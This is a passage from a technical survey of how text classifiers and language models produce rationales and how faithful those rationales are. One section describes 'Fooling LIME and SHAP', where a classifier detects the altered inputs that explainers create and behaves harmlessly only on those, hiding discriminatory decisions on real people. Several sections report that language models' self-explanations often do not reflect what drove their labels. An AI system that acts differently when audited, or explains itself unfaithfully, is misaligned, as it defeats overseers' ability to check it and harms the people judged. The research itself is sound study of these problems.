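| MultiRC | 87.6 | 86.6 | 51 | 50 |

The earlier result for Movies dates from 2008, and a later system with an F1 of 97.4 is a fairer comparison. Even so, WT5 classified well and produced rationales that people found about as convincing as human ones, and sometimes more so.

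WT5 also needed few written explanations. With explanations for only 100 of the e-SNLI training pairs, its label accuracy stayed about the same, and its explanations still matched the human ones better than the 2018 model's did. Highlights were harder to learn, and the model had almost no success when it had only about 100 annotated film reviews. After learning from the annotated film reviews, WT5 also marked passages in IMDb reviews, which came without highlights, and raters accepted 94% of these rationales. This is useful, but it also suggests that the model may be able to learn to explain largely apart from learning to label. Narang and colleagues warn that the model might simply make up a reasonable-sounding explanation.

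### Marking words with a second output

For extractive rationales, a joint model can mark words directly. An encoder such as BERT produces a vector for each word and one for the whole text. One small output layer, or "head", turns the vector for the whole text into a label. A second head turns each word's vector into a score sₜ between 0 and 1. If y* is the correct label and r* is the human mask, a typical loss is

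L = −log p(y* | x) − λ Σₜ [r*ₜ log sₜ + (1 − r*ₜ) log(1 − sₜ)]

where λ sets the weight of the second task. Another version has no second head and trains the classifier's attention weights to match the human highlights.

This loss doesn't require the label to depend on the marked words. It compares the label and the rationale with human answers, but has no term for how the label would change if the marked words changed. Suppose a model gives "negative" a probability of 0.95 for the example review. It scores the five words in "plot is dull" and "ending drags" at 0.9 and the other eight at 0.1, in line with the human mask. The label part of the loss is then 0.05, and the rationale part is 1.37 before weighting by λ. Both values stay the same even if the first head relies on "but".

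The same is true of written explanations. Sharing an encoder may encourage a link between the label and the explanation, because training on either task adjusts the same parameters. But Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that a large model may learn both tasks well without using the same information for both.

In SNLI, certain words in the hypothesis tend to go with certain labels, such as "nobody" with contradiction, so a classifier can do well without the premise. Camburu and colleagues trained two networks on the hypothesis alone, one to predict the label and one to write the explanation. On the first 100 test pairs, the label network got 66 right, while the explanation network wrote the equivalent of about 7 correct explanations. A joint model could therefore get many of its labels from such shortcuts and compare the premise with the hypothesis only to write the explanation.

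### Comparing joint models with pipelines

The joint setup is appealing in practice because a single model labels accurately and writes fluent rationales for the label it has chosen. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested this with the smaller T5-Base. Adding rationales lowered label accuracy by only 0.14 points on e-SNLI, but by 4.32 points on the commonsense questions in CoS-E 1.0 and 6.14 on those in CoS-E 1.11.

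The joint model still did better than a pipeline of two T5 models, in which one wrote a rationale from the input and the other predicted the label from the rationale. On CoS-E 1.0, the joint model had half as many parameters and reached 64.84% accuracy, compared with 53.47% for the pipeline. The pipeline did worse partly because even a human explanation doesn't always contain enough information to answer the question.

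To compare the rationales themselves, the researchers trained a classifier to predict labels from human rationales. It never received the original input, except for the answer choices in CoS-E. They then measured its accuracy on rationales from each source.

| Dataset | Human rationales | Joint model's rationales | Pipeline's rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 97.67% | 90.52% | 89.11% |
| CoS-E 1.0 | 84.84% | 62.00% | 53.47% |
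| CoS-E 1.11 | 68.63% | 53.15% | 45.45% |

Wiegreffe and colleagues attribute the gap to the pipeline's first model, which trains on rationales but never on labels, so it has to infer a label implicitly before it can generate a rationale for it. They suggest that the gap is small on e-SNLI because about 549,000 training pairs share just three labels, which gives the pipeline many examples from which to learn what a rationale for each label looks like.

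The comparison counts correct labels, so a rationale that clearly supports a wrong answer counts as a failure. Some of the joint model's lead probably reflects better answers rather than better explanations. The joint model's label accuracy on CoS-E 1.0 was 64.84%, close to the 62.00% that the classifier achieved using the model's rationales, which suggests that most of the rationales support the label the model chose.

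A rationale can indicate a label without explaining it. *FRAME* (Chan, Nie and colleagues, 2022) notes that a "rationale" that only repeats the predicted label is as consistent with that label as possible, and treats consistency as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. Training on the CoS-E dataset may even teach models to repeat the answer, since 58% of the human explanations in version 1.0 contain it.

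### Testing whether label and rationale are linked

Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore devised two tests of how the joint model behaves when its input changes. The first, "robustness equivalence", adds random noise to the vectors of the input words. If the same computation supports both the label and the rationale, both should break down at about the same noise level. If the label changes while the rationale stays good, or the reverse, the two can't be strongly linked.

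Label quality is easy to measure, as accuracy and as the share of labels that change. For rationale quality, the researchers measured how much a rationale helps a classifier that also receives the input:

quality = accuracy with input and rationale − accuracy with input alone

Even without noise, this was −6.21 points for the joint model on CoS-E 1.0, compared with +21.26 for human rationales. The value can be negative because a rationale for a wrong answer can mislead the classifier.

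On CoS-E 1.0, label accuracy fell most sharply as the noise variance rose from 15 to 20, and rationale quality was lowest at 20. For the hamburger question, the model with a noise variance of 10 still answered "have fun" and explained that "eating a hamburger with friends is fun". At 20, it gave no valid answer, and its explanation was "a hamburger is a hamburger". Results on the other two datasets were similar, so the model passed the test.

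However, at high noise levels the model often failed to write coherent text. It sometimes left out the marker between label and rationale, and the researchers then counted the label as wrong. Two unrelated processes that share an encoder and a text generator would also fail together under these conditions. The test can detect a rationale that doesn't respond to damage in the input, but joint failure is weaker evidence that the label and rationale are specifically linked.

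The second test, "feature importance agreement", asks whether the same input words matter for both outputs. If ℓₖ is the model's score for the k-th token it writes, then the importance of input word xᵢ is

a_label(xᵢ) = Σ ‖∂ℓₖ/∂xᵢ‖₁, summed over the tokens of the label

a_rationale(xᵢ) = Σ ‖∂ℓₖ/∂xᵢ‖₁, summed over the tokens of the rationale

Each term measures how strongly a small change in the word's vector would change the score. The researchers masked the top 10%, 20% or 30% of words by one of these measures, retrained the model on the masked texts and checked the effect on the other output. Masking the words most important for the label damaged the rationales more than random masking did. Masking the words most important for the rationale lowered label accuracy more than random masking, but less than masking the words most important for the label itself. These results held on all three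 datasets.

Random masking is a weak baseline because a few words carry the meaning of most questions, and separate models for answering and explaining would probably both need them. The test also retrains the model, so it measures how useful the words are to a new model, and the original model may have used them differently.

Passing both tests is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, as Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the premise is "Two women are talking" and the hypothesis is "Two friends are talking". A model might answer "neutral" only because "friends" is common in neutral hypotheses, and then explain that two women who are talking need not be friends. Both outputs depend on "friends", and enough noise in that word would damage both, so the model could pass the tests. The explanation would still be unfaithful, because it describes a comparison of the two sentences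 that the model did not use to choose the label.

### Adding faithfulness to the loss

A more direct approach is to train for a link. Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022), in *UNIREX*, add losses based on comprehensiveness and sufficiency to the usual ones for labels and human highlights:

L = L_label + α_c L_comp + α_s L_suff + α_p L_highlights

L_comp = max(−m, C(x) − C(x∖r)) + m

L_suff = max(−m, C(r) − C(x)) + m

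Here C(·) is the negative log-probability of the correct label for a given text, r is the text of the highest-scoring words, and m is a margin that stops either loss from falling without limit. The first new loss falls when removing the rationale makes the correct label less likely, and the second falls when the rationale alone makes that label more likely.

These losses can distinguish classifiers that the simpler loss could not, such as the two imagined classifiers used earlier to illustrate the faithfulness scores. The one that relies on "plot is dull" and "ending drags" gives "negative" a probability of 0.95 on the full review, 0.90 on the rationale and 0.40 on the rest. With m = 1, its two new losses add up to 1.19. The one that relies on "but" gives 0.95, 0.50 and 0.93, and its losses add up to 2.62, so training would push it to rely more on the marked words.

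The new losses train the classifier to behave as the rationale implies. They don't train the marking head directly, because picking the highest-scoring words has no usable gradient. One version is a joint model in the strict sense because both heads share an encoder, which learns from all the losses. Another version uses two separate networks.

On SST with two labels, the new losses raised the two-network version's comprehensiveness from 0.142 to 0.319 and improved its sufficiency from 0.255 to 0.167. Accuracy fell from 94.86% to 93.81%. The shared-encoder version had similar comprehensiveness (0.302) and accuracy (93.68%), and better sufficiency (0.113). Across five datasets, the best version beat the comparison methods by an average of 32.9% on a composite score for faithfulness, plausibility and accuracy.

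These are good results, but here too the system trained on nearly the same quantities that the scores measure. In one of the paper's experiments, Chan and colleagues replaced the learned rationale with fixed word scores and trained the classifier to match them. When the scores followed human highlights, comprehensiveness was 0.232. When they were reversed, so that the words people had not highlighted counted as most important, comprehensiveness was 0.242, although sufficiency was worse (0.357 against 0.249). Training can evidently make a classifier depend more on words that people consider irrelevant. If it does, a rationale made of those words is more faithful, but the classifier may be worse as a result.

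Their user study also shows the risk of training on human highlights. Annotators saw sentences with each system's highlights and guessed which label the system had predicted. They guessed correctly only 41.2% of the time for A2R, a selector-predictor system with added training on human highlights. A2R often predicted the wrong label while highlighting words that people would choose for the right one.

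### Training attention on human highlights

Supervised attention is meant to make the classifier itself attend to the right words. Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, tested it with the loss L = L_label + λL_attention. L_attention measures the distance between BERT's attention and a pattern concentrated on the human highlights. BERT's attention here is the attention from its start marker to each word, averaged over the last layer. They compared several distance measures and tuned λ for each.

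Their most informative comparison trained the attention on random words instead of human highlights. For each training text, they picked as many words as the annotators had highlighted, avoiding the highlighted ones where possible. This often improved classification about as much as human highlights did, probably because the extra task adds noise to training and so reduces overfitting. When the researchers shuffled the labels so that there was no real pattern to learn, an ordinary BERT began to fit the random labels after about 100 training steps, while models with attention trained on either human highlights or random words did not.

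Attention did move toward the highlights. With one of the distance measures, on the full SST training set, the chance that a highlighted word received more attention than an unhighlighted one rose from 0.49 to 0.83. The researchers then calculated the same chance using scores from SHAP, a post-hoc method that estimates each word's contribution to the prediction, and it fell from 0.64 to 0.61. SHAP therefore gives no sign that the model had started to reason more like a person, although the attention weights alone would suggest that it had. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge that SHAP may miss subtle changes.

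Human highlights did help more than random words when the training data contained a strong false clue. The researchers altered the punctuation in 75% of a set of 500 film reviews so that positive ones contained exclamation marks and negative ones question marks. An ordinary BERT trained on these scored an F1 of 0.55 on unaltered reviews. Training attention on human highlights raised this to 0.83 with one distance measure, compared with 0.57 for random words. But when the researchers swapped the clues, putting question marks in positive reviews and exclamation marks in negative ones, the score was 0.01. The classifier had learned to use the words as well, but it still followed the punctuation whenever the clue was present.

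### Two labels from one language model

The two-headed design has returned in large language models, now with written explanations. *CLSGen* adds a classification head to Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, because the probabilities that language models state in words are unreliable. When trained on labels alone, the model produced almost no usable text after the 11th pass through the data, and its written labels diverged from the head's from the outset. *CLSGen* therefore minimizes L = L_label + L_text, which gives the two losses equal weight.

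The training explanations come from another language model, which gets up to five attempts at each example. The first attempt that ends in the correct label becomes training data, and the program discards the example if all five fail. The trained model reads a document, and its head calculates a probability. The model then writes an explanation that ends with a label in words, so it gives two labels for each document.

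Two of the tasks were to predict from hospital discharge notes whether a patient would die within 30 days or within 90 days. The third was to judge whether a medical abstract supports a claim. The head ranked a random positive case above a random negative one with probability 0.859, 0.857 and 0.946, respectively. For 30-day deaths, this was about the same as a small network trained from scratch (0.858), but on the other two tasks the head beat all the comparison methods.

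The paper presents close agreement between the outputs as strong evidence that the explanation matches the actual classification. A separate language model judged that the explanation disagreed with the written label in fewer than 0.2% of the readable outputs for hospital notes and about 5% of those for medical claims. But that check compares two parts of the same text, and the written label agreed less closely with the head's label. With the head's probability cut at 0.5, their agreement was 0.61 for both hospital tasks and 0.87 for medical claims, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

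Even when the two labels agree, the explanation cannot have contributed to the head's probability, because the head reads the model's state at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any of the explanation. When the labels differ, the explanation usually supports the one that the head did not choose.

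## Explaining a label after it is given (post-hoc)

A post-hoc explainer starts with a finished classifier and a label the classifier has already chosen. The classifier still reads the full text and does not have to learn a second task, so explaining its labels does not reduce its accuracy. The approach works with almost any classifier, including one that another company built or that has been in use for years.

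### Scoring words by gradients

A neural classifier represents each word as a vector of numbers, eᵢ, and uses these vectors to calculate a score, s, for each label. The gradient ∂s/∂eᵢ shows how fast the score would change if the numbers in the vector changed slightly. Training uses gradients to adjust the classifier's parameters. An explainer leaves the parameters alone and looks at how the score responds to the words. Two common formulas are

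saliency = ‖∂s/∂eᵢ‖₁

Input×Gradient = eᵢ · ∂s/∂eᵢ

Saliency adds up the sizes of the slopes, ignoring whether each is positive or negative. Input×Gradient multiplies each slope by the matching number in the word's vector and adds up the results. This estimates how much the score would fall if the vector shrank to zero, assuming the slopes stayed constant.

Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the difference. For the label "negative", three words of the example review might have these values:

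| Word | Vector | Gradient | Saliency | Input×Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull | (0.8, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.4) | 1.9 | 1.40 |
| charming | (−0.6, 0.9) | (1.0, −0.2) | 1.2 | −0.78 |
| and | (0.1, 0.2) | (0.9, 0.3) | 1.2 | 0.15 |

Both formulas rank "dull" first. Saliency gives "charming" and "and" the same score, while Input×Gradient shows that "charming" counts against "negative" and that "and" hardly matters.

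Gradient methods score every word with one forward and one backward pass through the classifier, so they are fast even for large models. However, they require access to the classifier's parameters. Gradients also describe the effect of tiny changes to a word's vector, and they may not stay constant when the word is removed.

### Deleting words and fitting a simple model

Deletion methods need only the classifier's outputs. The simplest one removes a single word w and measures the drop in the probability of the chosen label y:

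influence(w) = p(y | x) − p(y | x without w)

Suppose the probability of "negative" falls from 0.95 to 0.81 without "dull" and to 0.88 without "drags", so their influences are 0.14 and 0.07. Deleting both words might lower the probability to 0.40, a drop of 0.55, far more than the two separate drops combined. Either word can support the label on its own, so deleting them one at a time understates the importance of both.

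LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, deletes several words at once. It makes many copies of the text with different words missing and records the classifier's probability for each. It then looks for a simple linear model g that minimizes

Σ π(x′) [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

Here f(x′) is the classifier's probability for the copy x′. The weight π(x′) is larger for copies closer to the original, and Ω(g) penalizes explanations that use many words.

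To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that only "charming", "dull" and "drags" can go missing. That gives eight copies:

| Words kept out of the three | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|
| charming, dull, drags | 0.95 |
| charming, dull | 0.88 |
| charming, drags | 0.81 |
| charming | 0.40 |
| dull, drags | 0.99 |
| dull | 0.95 |
| drags | 0.92 |
| none | 0.60 |

If all the copies have equal weight and there is no penalty, a word's coefficient is the average probability with the word minus the average without it. For "dull", this is 0.9425 − 0.6825 = 0.26. The full model is

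g = 0.63 + 0.26 · dull + 0.21 · drags − 0.105 · charming

where each word counts as 1 if present and 0 if missing. The rationale for "negative" is therefore "dull" and "drags".

The linear model only approximates the classifier. When "charming" is the only word kept, the linear model predicts 0.525, but the classifier outputs 0.40. The coefficients also depend on how the copies are weighted. If the copies with at most one word missing had nearly all the weight, the coefficient of "dull" would move toward 0.14, its influence in the one-word test. For a real review, LIME can try only a random sample of the possible copies, so two runs may give different coefficients. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty in LIME's explanations. One common version of SHAP fits the same kind of linear model but takes its weights from game theory.

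Even approximate explanations can reveal serious faults. According to *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023), LIME's explanations made it easy to see that a classifier of posts about Christianity and atheism relied on quirks of the dataset.

### Training a separate explainer

An explainer can also learn from human rationales. Pruthi, Dhingra and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly- and Semi-supervised Evidence Extraction*, start from the probability of a label y and a rationale r together, which factors in two ways:

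p(y, r | x) = p(r | x) · p(y | x, r)

p(y, r | x) = p(y | x) · p(r | x, y)

The first line corresponds to "extract, then classify". If the label depends only on the rationale, the last factor in that line becomes p(y | r), as in the ante-hoc setup. The second line corresponds to "classify, then extract", which makes better use of scarce highlights because every labeled text can help train p(y | x) and only p(r | x, y) needs texts with highlights. For film reviews, Pruthi and colleagues had 25,000 training texts with labels but only 1,200 with highlights.

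The classifier is BERT, and the extractor is a conditional random field, which marks each word as in or out of the rationale while taking the neighboring marks into account. The extractor has separate weights for each label, so "brilliant" can raise the chance of selection in a positive review and lower it in a negative one.

On film reviews, the extractor's F1 against human highlights was 46.3 out of 100, compared with 42.6 for an extractor trained without the classification task and 27.7 for taking the words with the most attention, as in FRESH. Classification accuracy was 93.2%, compared with 93.1% for the classifier alone. For detecting propaganda in news sentences, the three extraction scores were 41.2, 39.1 and 27.4, and classification F1 fell from 65.8 to 64.9. It could fall because the classifier and the extractor share one BERT model and train at the same time. The system is therefore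 post-hoc in that it produces the label before the explanation, but training the extractor also changes the classifier.

Such an extractor might select "plot is dull" from the example review when given the label "negative", and "cast is charming" when given "positive". Pruthi and colleagues show that their system does this on real reviews. They recommend comparing the selections for both labels when the classifier is unsure. But an extractor that can find supporting text for either label will also find it for a label that the classifier chose for reasons unrelated to that text.

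Pruthi and colleagues call the output "evidence", meaning text that lets a user check the label, and distinguish it from an explanation of the classifier. In their example, "A horror movie that lacks cohesion", a classifier may rely on "horror" because horror films tend to get lower ratings, whereas a person would point to "lacks cohesion".

Written rationales raise the same problem. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (Sarumi, Welch and Braun, 2026) uses 488 natural language inference items that four annotators labeled and explained. Its post-hoc explainer is a language model that receives the sentences, information about an annotator and the classifier's probabilities, and writes an explanation for that annotator's label. A second version receives the classifier's internal vector instead of its probabilities. The second version's explanations were slightly closer in meaning to the annotators' own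 (53.4 against 51.0 out of 100) but slightly further away in wording (24.0 against 24.5). Access to the vector could make an explanation more faithful, but these scores can't be used to tell whether it did, because they measure resemblance to what people wrote.

### A rationale with no part in the decision

A post-hoc explainer could pick words at random without changing any label, whereas random selection would ruin an ante-hoc classifier, because its predictor receives only the selected words. The design of a post-hoc system therefore gives no reason to expect faithfulness, and researchers have to test for it. Most tests remove words and check how the output changes, even though texts with missing words may be unlike the classifier's training data. Another arrangement, predict-select-verify, checks whether the classifier gives the same label when it receives only the rationale.

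Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that a developer can deliberately mislead explainers that work by altering the input. They built classifiers that judged people by race or gender alone, for example when predicting which defendants would reoffend. They also trained a detector to tell real records from the altered copies that LIME and SHAP create. The final system was

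e(x) = f(x) if x looks real, and ψ(x) if x looks altered

where f discriminates and ψ uses only harmless features. Real people still received discriminatory decisions. LIME and SHAP learned mainly from the altered copies, so their explanations pointed to harmless features.

These experiments used tables of personal data, not text. A similar trick would probably work on text classifiers, since a review with words missing at random is easy to recognize. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defense against such attacks. But even a classifier that wasn't built to deceive may treat altered texts differently from real ones, and LIME's coefficients then describe its behavior on the altered texts.

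### Asking a language model which words mattered

Users of a language model can ask it for the important words. The model first labels the review and then, in reply to a second request, lists "dull" and "drags". One network produces both outputs, as in the joint setup, but the label is fixed before the second request, so the timing is post-hoc.

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, point out that the shared parameters could in principle let the model access or simulate its own classification. But nothing ensures that it does, and it could instead process the review again and list the words a person would probably choose.

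They devised a test that needs no probabilities. They replaced the listed words with a marker for redacted text and asked the model to classify the result in a new conversation, where it could also answer "unknown". If the listed words were necessary for the label, the model should no longer be able to give it. In other versions, they asked the model to do the redacting, or to edit the text so that the label would change.

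No type of explanation was reliable across models and tasks. On film reviews, editing was the most faithful type for Llama 2, listing words for Mistral and redaction for Falcon 40B. The largest Llama 2 model's word lists were faithful on only two of four tasks, not including film reviews. Rewording the requests made little difference. These models are now old, and the study left out all texts they mislabeled, but later researchers have kept its basic design.

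Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, limited each explanation to one word. When they redacted the word that a 7-billion-parameter model had named, the label changed for 12.0% of tweets in a sentiment task, 19.9% of natural language inference pairs and 24.8% of news items. Low rates don't prove that the model named the wrong words, since other words may support the same label. But on a sample of 1,000 tweets, redacting the word with the greatest influence by the deletion formula changed 34.2% of the labels, compared with 12.4% for the model's own choices, so there was often a more important word than the one the model named.

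Training the model to name the most influential word raised the rates to 30.0% for tweets and 45.7% for inference pairs, but lowered the rate for news to 19.9%. A model with 13 billion parameters improved on all three tasks. Training on correct labels did not produce comparable gains. Learning one type of explanation, such as listing words, also tended to make the other types more faithful. After this training, the model's explanations are in effect quick predictions of what a deletion test would find.

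### Named words against computed scores

Two studies compare the words that language models name with scores computed from the same models, and they reach opposite conclusions.

Brandl and Eberle (2026) tested versions of Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Mistral with 7 to 12 billion parameters in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*. They measured how well the models' self-explanations agreed with human highlights, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 for English sentences from film reviews, 0.12 to 0.48 for news articles with signs of forced labor, and 0.12 to 0.24 for evidence about climate claims. The human annotators of the climate evidence agreed with each other at only 0.36.

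To test faithfulness on the film and forced-labor tasks, they masked words step by step and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell relative to the alternative. They compared the words the model picked with human highlights and with words scored by two computed methods, Input×Gradient and layer-wise relevance propagation. The latter passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the words. Masking the words the model picked caused the steepest fall, especially over the first 5% to 10% of the text. The computed methods often gave high scores to formatting, such as the marker that opens the model's input.

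This comparison favored the models' words. The models had selected words without ranking them, so Brandl and Eberle ordered them by testing which lowered the probability most when masked. They ordered the human highlights the same way but kept the computed methods' own rankings. Masking the models' words in random order had a weaker effect, so some of the apparent faithfulness came from the search for the best order.

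In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) found the computed methods more faithful than asking the model to name the important words. They tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on e-SNLI, FEVER and medical biographies, where the task is to identify the person's occupation. They asked each model to name as many words as the annotators had highlighted, and selected the same number by attention, saliency or Input×Gradient. They then masked each set of words and counted how many labels changed.

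Some models were so poor at e-SNLI and FEVER that the test could not work. The original Mistral model changed none of its e-SNLI labels even when all the text was masked, so no rationale could appear faithful. The researchers therefore repeated all the tests after training the models on each task. The table shows the results for Llama 3. Agreement is the F1 score against human highlights, out of 100, and the last three columns give the percentage of labels that changed.

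| Task | Version of Llama 3 | Agreement, named words | Agreement, Input×Gradient | Changed, named words | Changed, Input×Gradient | Changed, random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | Original | 43.07 | 44.59 | 15.33 | 22.67 | 18.00 |
| e-SNLI | Trained on task | 30.03 | 49.22 | 22.33 | 46.00 | 28.33 |
| FEVER | Original | 28.76 | 35.27 | 1.33 | 16.33 | 12.67 |
| FEVER | Trained on task | 32.58 | 36.30 | 11.33 | 14.00 | 8.67 |
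| Biographies | Original | 59.99 | 45.61 | 36.94 | 28.83 | 4.50 |
| Biographies | Trained on task | 59.76 | 46.68 | 16.07 | 18.75 | 0.89 |

After training, masking the words chosen by the best computed method changed more labels than masking the words the models named, for all three models on all three tasks. On e-SNLI, masking the words that Llama 3 named changed fewer labels than masking random words. One possible reason is that models sometimes listed the wrong number of words or words that were not in the text, which left fewer words to mask.

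Agreement with people followed a different pattern. Before training, the named words were closer to human highlights than any computed selection in four of the nine combinations of model and task, including all three with biographies. After training, they were closer in only two. On FEVER, random words scored 33.90, so Llama 3's results there are weak evidence about plausibility.

The biographies show why agreement with people cannot establish faithfulness. After training, the words Llama 3 named agreed with people's choices about as well as before, but the share of labels that depended on those words fell from 36.94% to 16.07%. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest the trained model had learned to use more clues in the rest of the text. The trained model's named words also agreed with people much better than the words Input×Gradient picked, yet masking them changed slightly fewer labels. That last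 difference is only about three biographies out of about 100 in the dataset.

The original Llama 3 model does fit Brandl and Eberle's conclusion on this task. It already classified 83% of the biographies correctly, and masking the words it named changed more labels than masking the words picked by any computed method. The words a model names may therefore be a reasonable guide to what it relied on if it can do the task without further training, at least when the evidence consists of a few obvious keywords.

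### How the choice of measure changes the ranking

The two studies' measures also favor different rationales. Removing "dull" from the example review lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.95 to 0.81. Brandl and Eberle's measure would count this as progress, but Fayyaz and colleagues' would not, because the label stays the same. Removing "drags" as well lowers the probability to 0.40 and changes the label. The gradual measure therefore favors rationales that include the strongest word, while counting changed labels favors those that include all the main supporting words. A model that lists the strongest word and otherwise only plausible ones would do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

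Tests that let the model rewrite the text are easier to pass. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with about 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, to edit film reviews and e-SNLI pairs so that the model's own label would change. The percentage of successful edits rose by 12 points with each doubling in model size.

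Kalyvas and colleagues suggest that larger models may understand their own decisions better, but these models may just write better edits. Changing "dull" to "gripping" and "drags" to "delights" would change the label given by almost any competent classifier, so we learn little about a particular model when its edit succeeds. In one of Madsen and colleagues' examples, Llama 2 was supposed to make as few edits as possible to a hostile film review. It replaced nearly the whole review with praise, which still counted as faithful under the test.

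Kalyvas and colleagues also had the models identify the key evidence before editing it. The edits then overlapped more with human highlights, so the explanations looked better to people. But the explanations were less faithful, since the edits changed the label less often.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, instead measured whether an explanation helps to predict a model's later answers, using question answering rather than classification. A second language model, GPT-5 mini, predicted a model's answer to a new question about the same passage, with or without an explanation of that model's previous answer. For Llama 3, showing GPT-5 mini the most influential sentence, as identified by a deletion method, raised the share of exact predictions by 16.9 percentage points. Showing it the most influential single token lowered the share by 0.3 points. An explanation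 that Llama 3 wrote after answering added 3.2 points, and step-by-step reasoning written before the answer added 24.0. The four types of explanation ranked in the same order for the other two models.

By this measure, a computed explanation can be much better or slightly worse than a written one, depending only on whether it shows a sentence or a token. Better predictions don't prove that the explanation describes how the model reached its answer. Llama 3's step-by-step reasoning also improved predictions of the other two models' answers, by an average of 18.2 points, so most of its value probably came from information about the passage rather than about Llama 3.

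## Whether a classifier uses the written rationale it is given

A written rationale can affect the label it explains only if it exists before the label and the classifier's decision depends on the rationale's content. A post-hoc rationale cannot affect the label because it is produced afterward.

### Three ways to supply a rationale

Suppose a language model reads the example review and writes, "The reviewer likes the actors, but the boring story and slow ending outweigh that." A second model could classify the review from this sentence alone. Researchers write this arrangement as R→O, where R is the rationale and O is the output label. If the second model also receives the review, which is the input I, the arrangement is IR→O. In chain-of-thought reasoning, one language model writes the sentence and then the label, with access to the review throughout.

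Only R→O forces the label to depend on the rationale. If the sentence had wrongly praised the plot, an R→O classifier could not have detected the mistake. In the other two arrangements, the model can take the label directly from the review. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen et al., 2023) points out that reasoning can come before an answer without causing it.

Even when a classifier predicts the label from the written rationale alone (R→O), the label is not guaranteed to depend on the rationale's argument. The classifier may use only the word "boring", just as a predictor given "plot is dull" may use only "dull".

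### Why higher accuracy is weak evidence of use

*Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports* (Gupta, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared these arrangements on 9,263 reports by investigators who had attended the scene of a death. The task was to identify suspected overdoses, which can take months to confirm. One type of rationale was a list of standard statements about expert-chosen warning signs, such as "There is injection equipment reported on-scene." The other consisted of sentences extracted from the report as evidence of those signs. The table shows macro F1 for two 8-billion-parameter language models after training on the task.

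| What the model receives | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Report alone | 0.811 | 0.766 |
| Extracted sentences alone | 0.778 | 0.765 |
| Report and extracted sentences | 0.829 | 0.831 |
| Report and standard statements | 0.812 | 0.776 |
| Report alone, but it must write the statements as well as the label | 0.779 | 0.768 |

Llama 3.1 did better when given the report and the extracted statements than when it produced the statements and the label in a single pass (0.812 against 0.779). Wiegreffe and colleagues had instead found that joint models beat pipelines. Gupta and colleagues attribute the conflict to the earlier pipeline giving the classifier only the rationale (R→O), whereas theirs also gave it the original input (IR→O). Their own R→O results support this, since the model did worse with the extracted statements alone than with the report alone.

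Llama 3.1 scored 0.811 from the report alone and 0.812 with the statements, and its accuracy was 83.2% either way. A classifier that ignored the statements would have done about as well. Most of the gap between 0.812 and the single-pass model's 0.779 comes from that model doing worse than a plain classifier, so the gap is weak evidence that a written rationale helps.

The extracted sentences helped more, especially with Qwen3. They add no facts to the full report, which the classifier already has. However, the extractor had learned from the majority votes of three larger language models, so its selection may pass on their judgment about which sentences matter. The gain suggests that the classifiers used the selection, but it doesn't show how. In one case, the classifier wrongly predicted that a death was not an overdose, although the extracted sentences mentioned a cut straw, a loose pill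 and powder. They also mentioned the family's denial of drug use, and Gupta and colleagues conclude that the classifier gave the objects too little weight against it. That is plausible, but testing it would require removing the denial and checking whether the prediction changed.

Rationales can also improve accuracy when the classifier doesn't receive any as input. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* trained models on Chinese tasks such as topic classification and stance detection. The most successful method calculated separate losses for labels and rationales, so that the long rationales didn't outweigh the labels. Compared with training on labels alone, it raised the average score from 73.4 to 77.0 for a 0.5-billion-parameter model and from 91.4 to 91.8 for a 32-billion-parameter model. The models output only labels in these tests, so the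 rationales can only have helped by changing what the models learned.

When the same trained models wrote a rationale before the label, their scores fell to 65.5 and 88.1. This fall is better evidence that the rationale influenced the label than many gains are. The researchers examined cases in which a 7-billion-parameter model chose the right label directly but the wrong one after reasoning. Most of the errors came from misreading part of the text rather than from faulty logic, and they carried through to the label. Without task training, writing a rationale first made almost no difference to the smallest model (−0.05 points) and helped the largest a little (+1.84).

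When a rationale does raise a classifier's accuracy, the classifier may be using only the label stated in the rationale. If the sentence about the example review ended with "so this is a negative review", a classifier could copy "negative" and ignore the story, the ending and the actors. If it did this for every review, it would be exactly as accurate as the model that wrote the rationales.

### Correcting for rationales that give the label away

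Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a score, LAS, that tries to account for this. They trained an observer, itself a T5 model, to predict the label that another model had chosen. The observer makes one prediction from the input x, one from the rationale r and one from both. If it predicts the label correctly from the rationale alone, the rationale counts as leaking. The score is then

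LAS₀ = average of (1[ŷ | x, r] − 1[ŷ | x]) over the nonleaking cases

LAS₁ = average of (1[ŷ | x, r] − 1[ŷ | x]) over the leaking cases

LAS = (LAS₀ + LAS₁) / 2

Here ŷ is the label that the model chose, and 1[ŷ | …] is 1 if the observer predicts it correctly from the listed information and 0 if not. For example, ten film reviews might give these results:

| Rationales | Number of reviews | Correct from the review | Correct from the review and rationale | Average difference |
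|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 8 | 5 | 8 | 0.375 |
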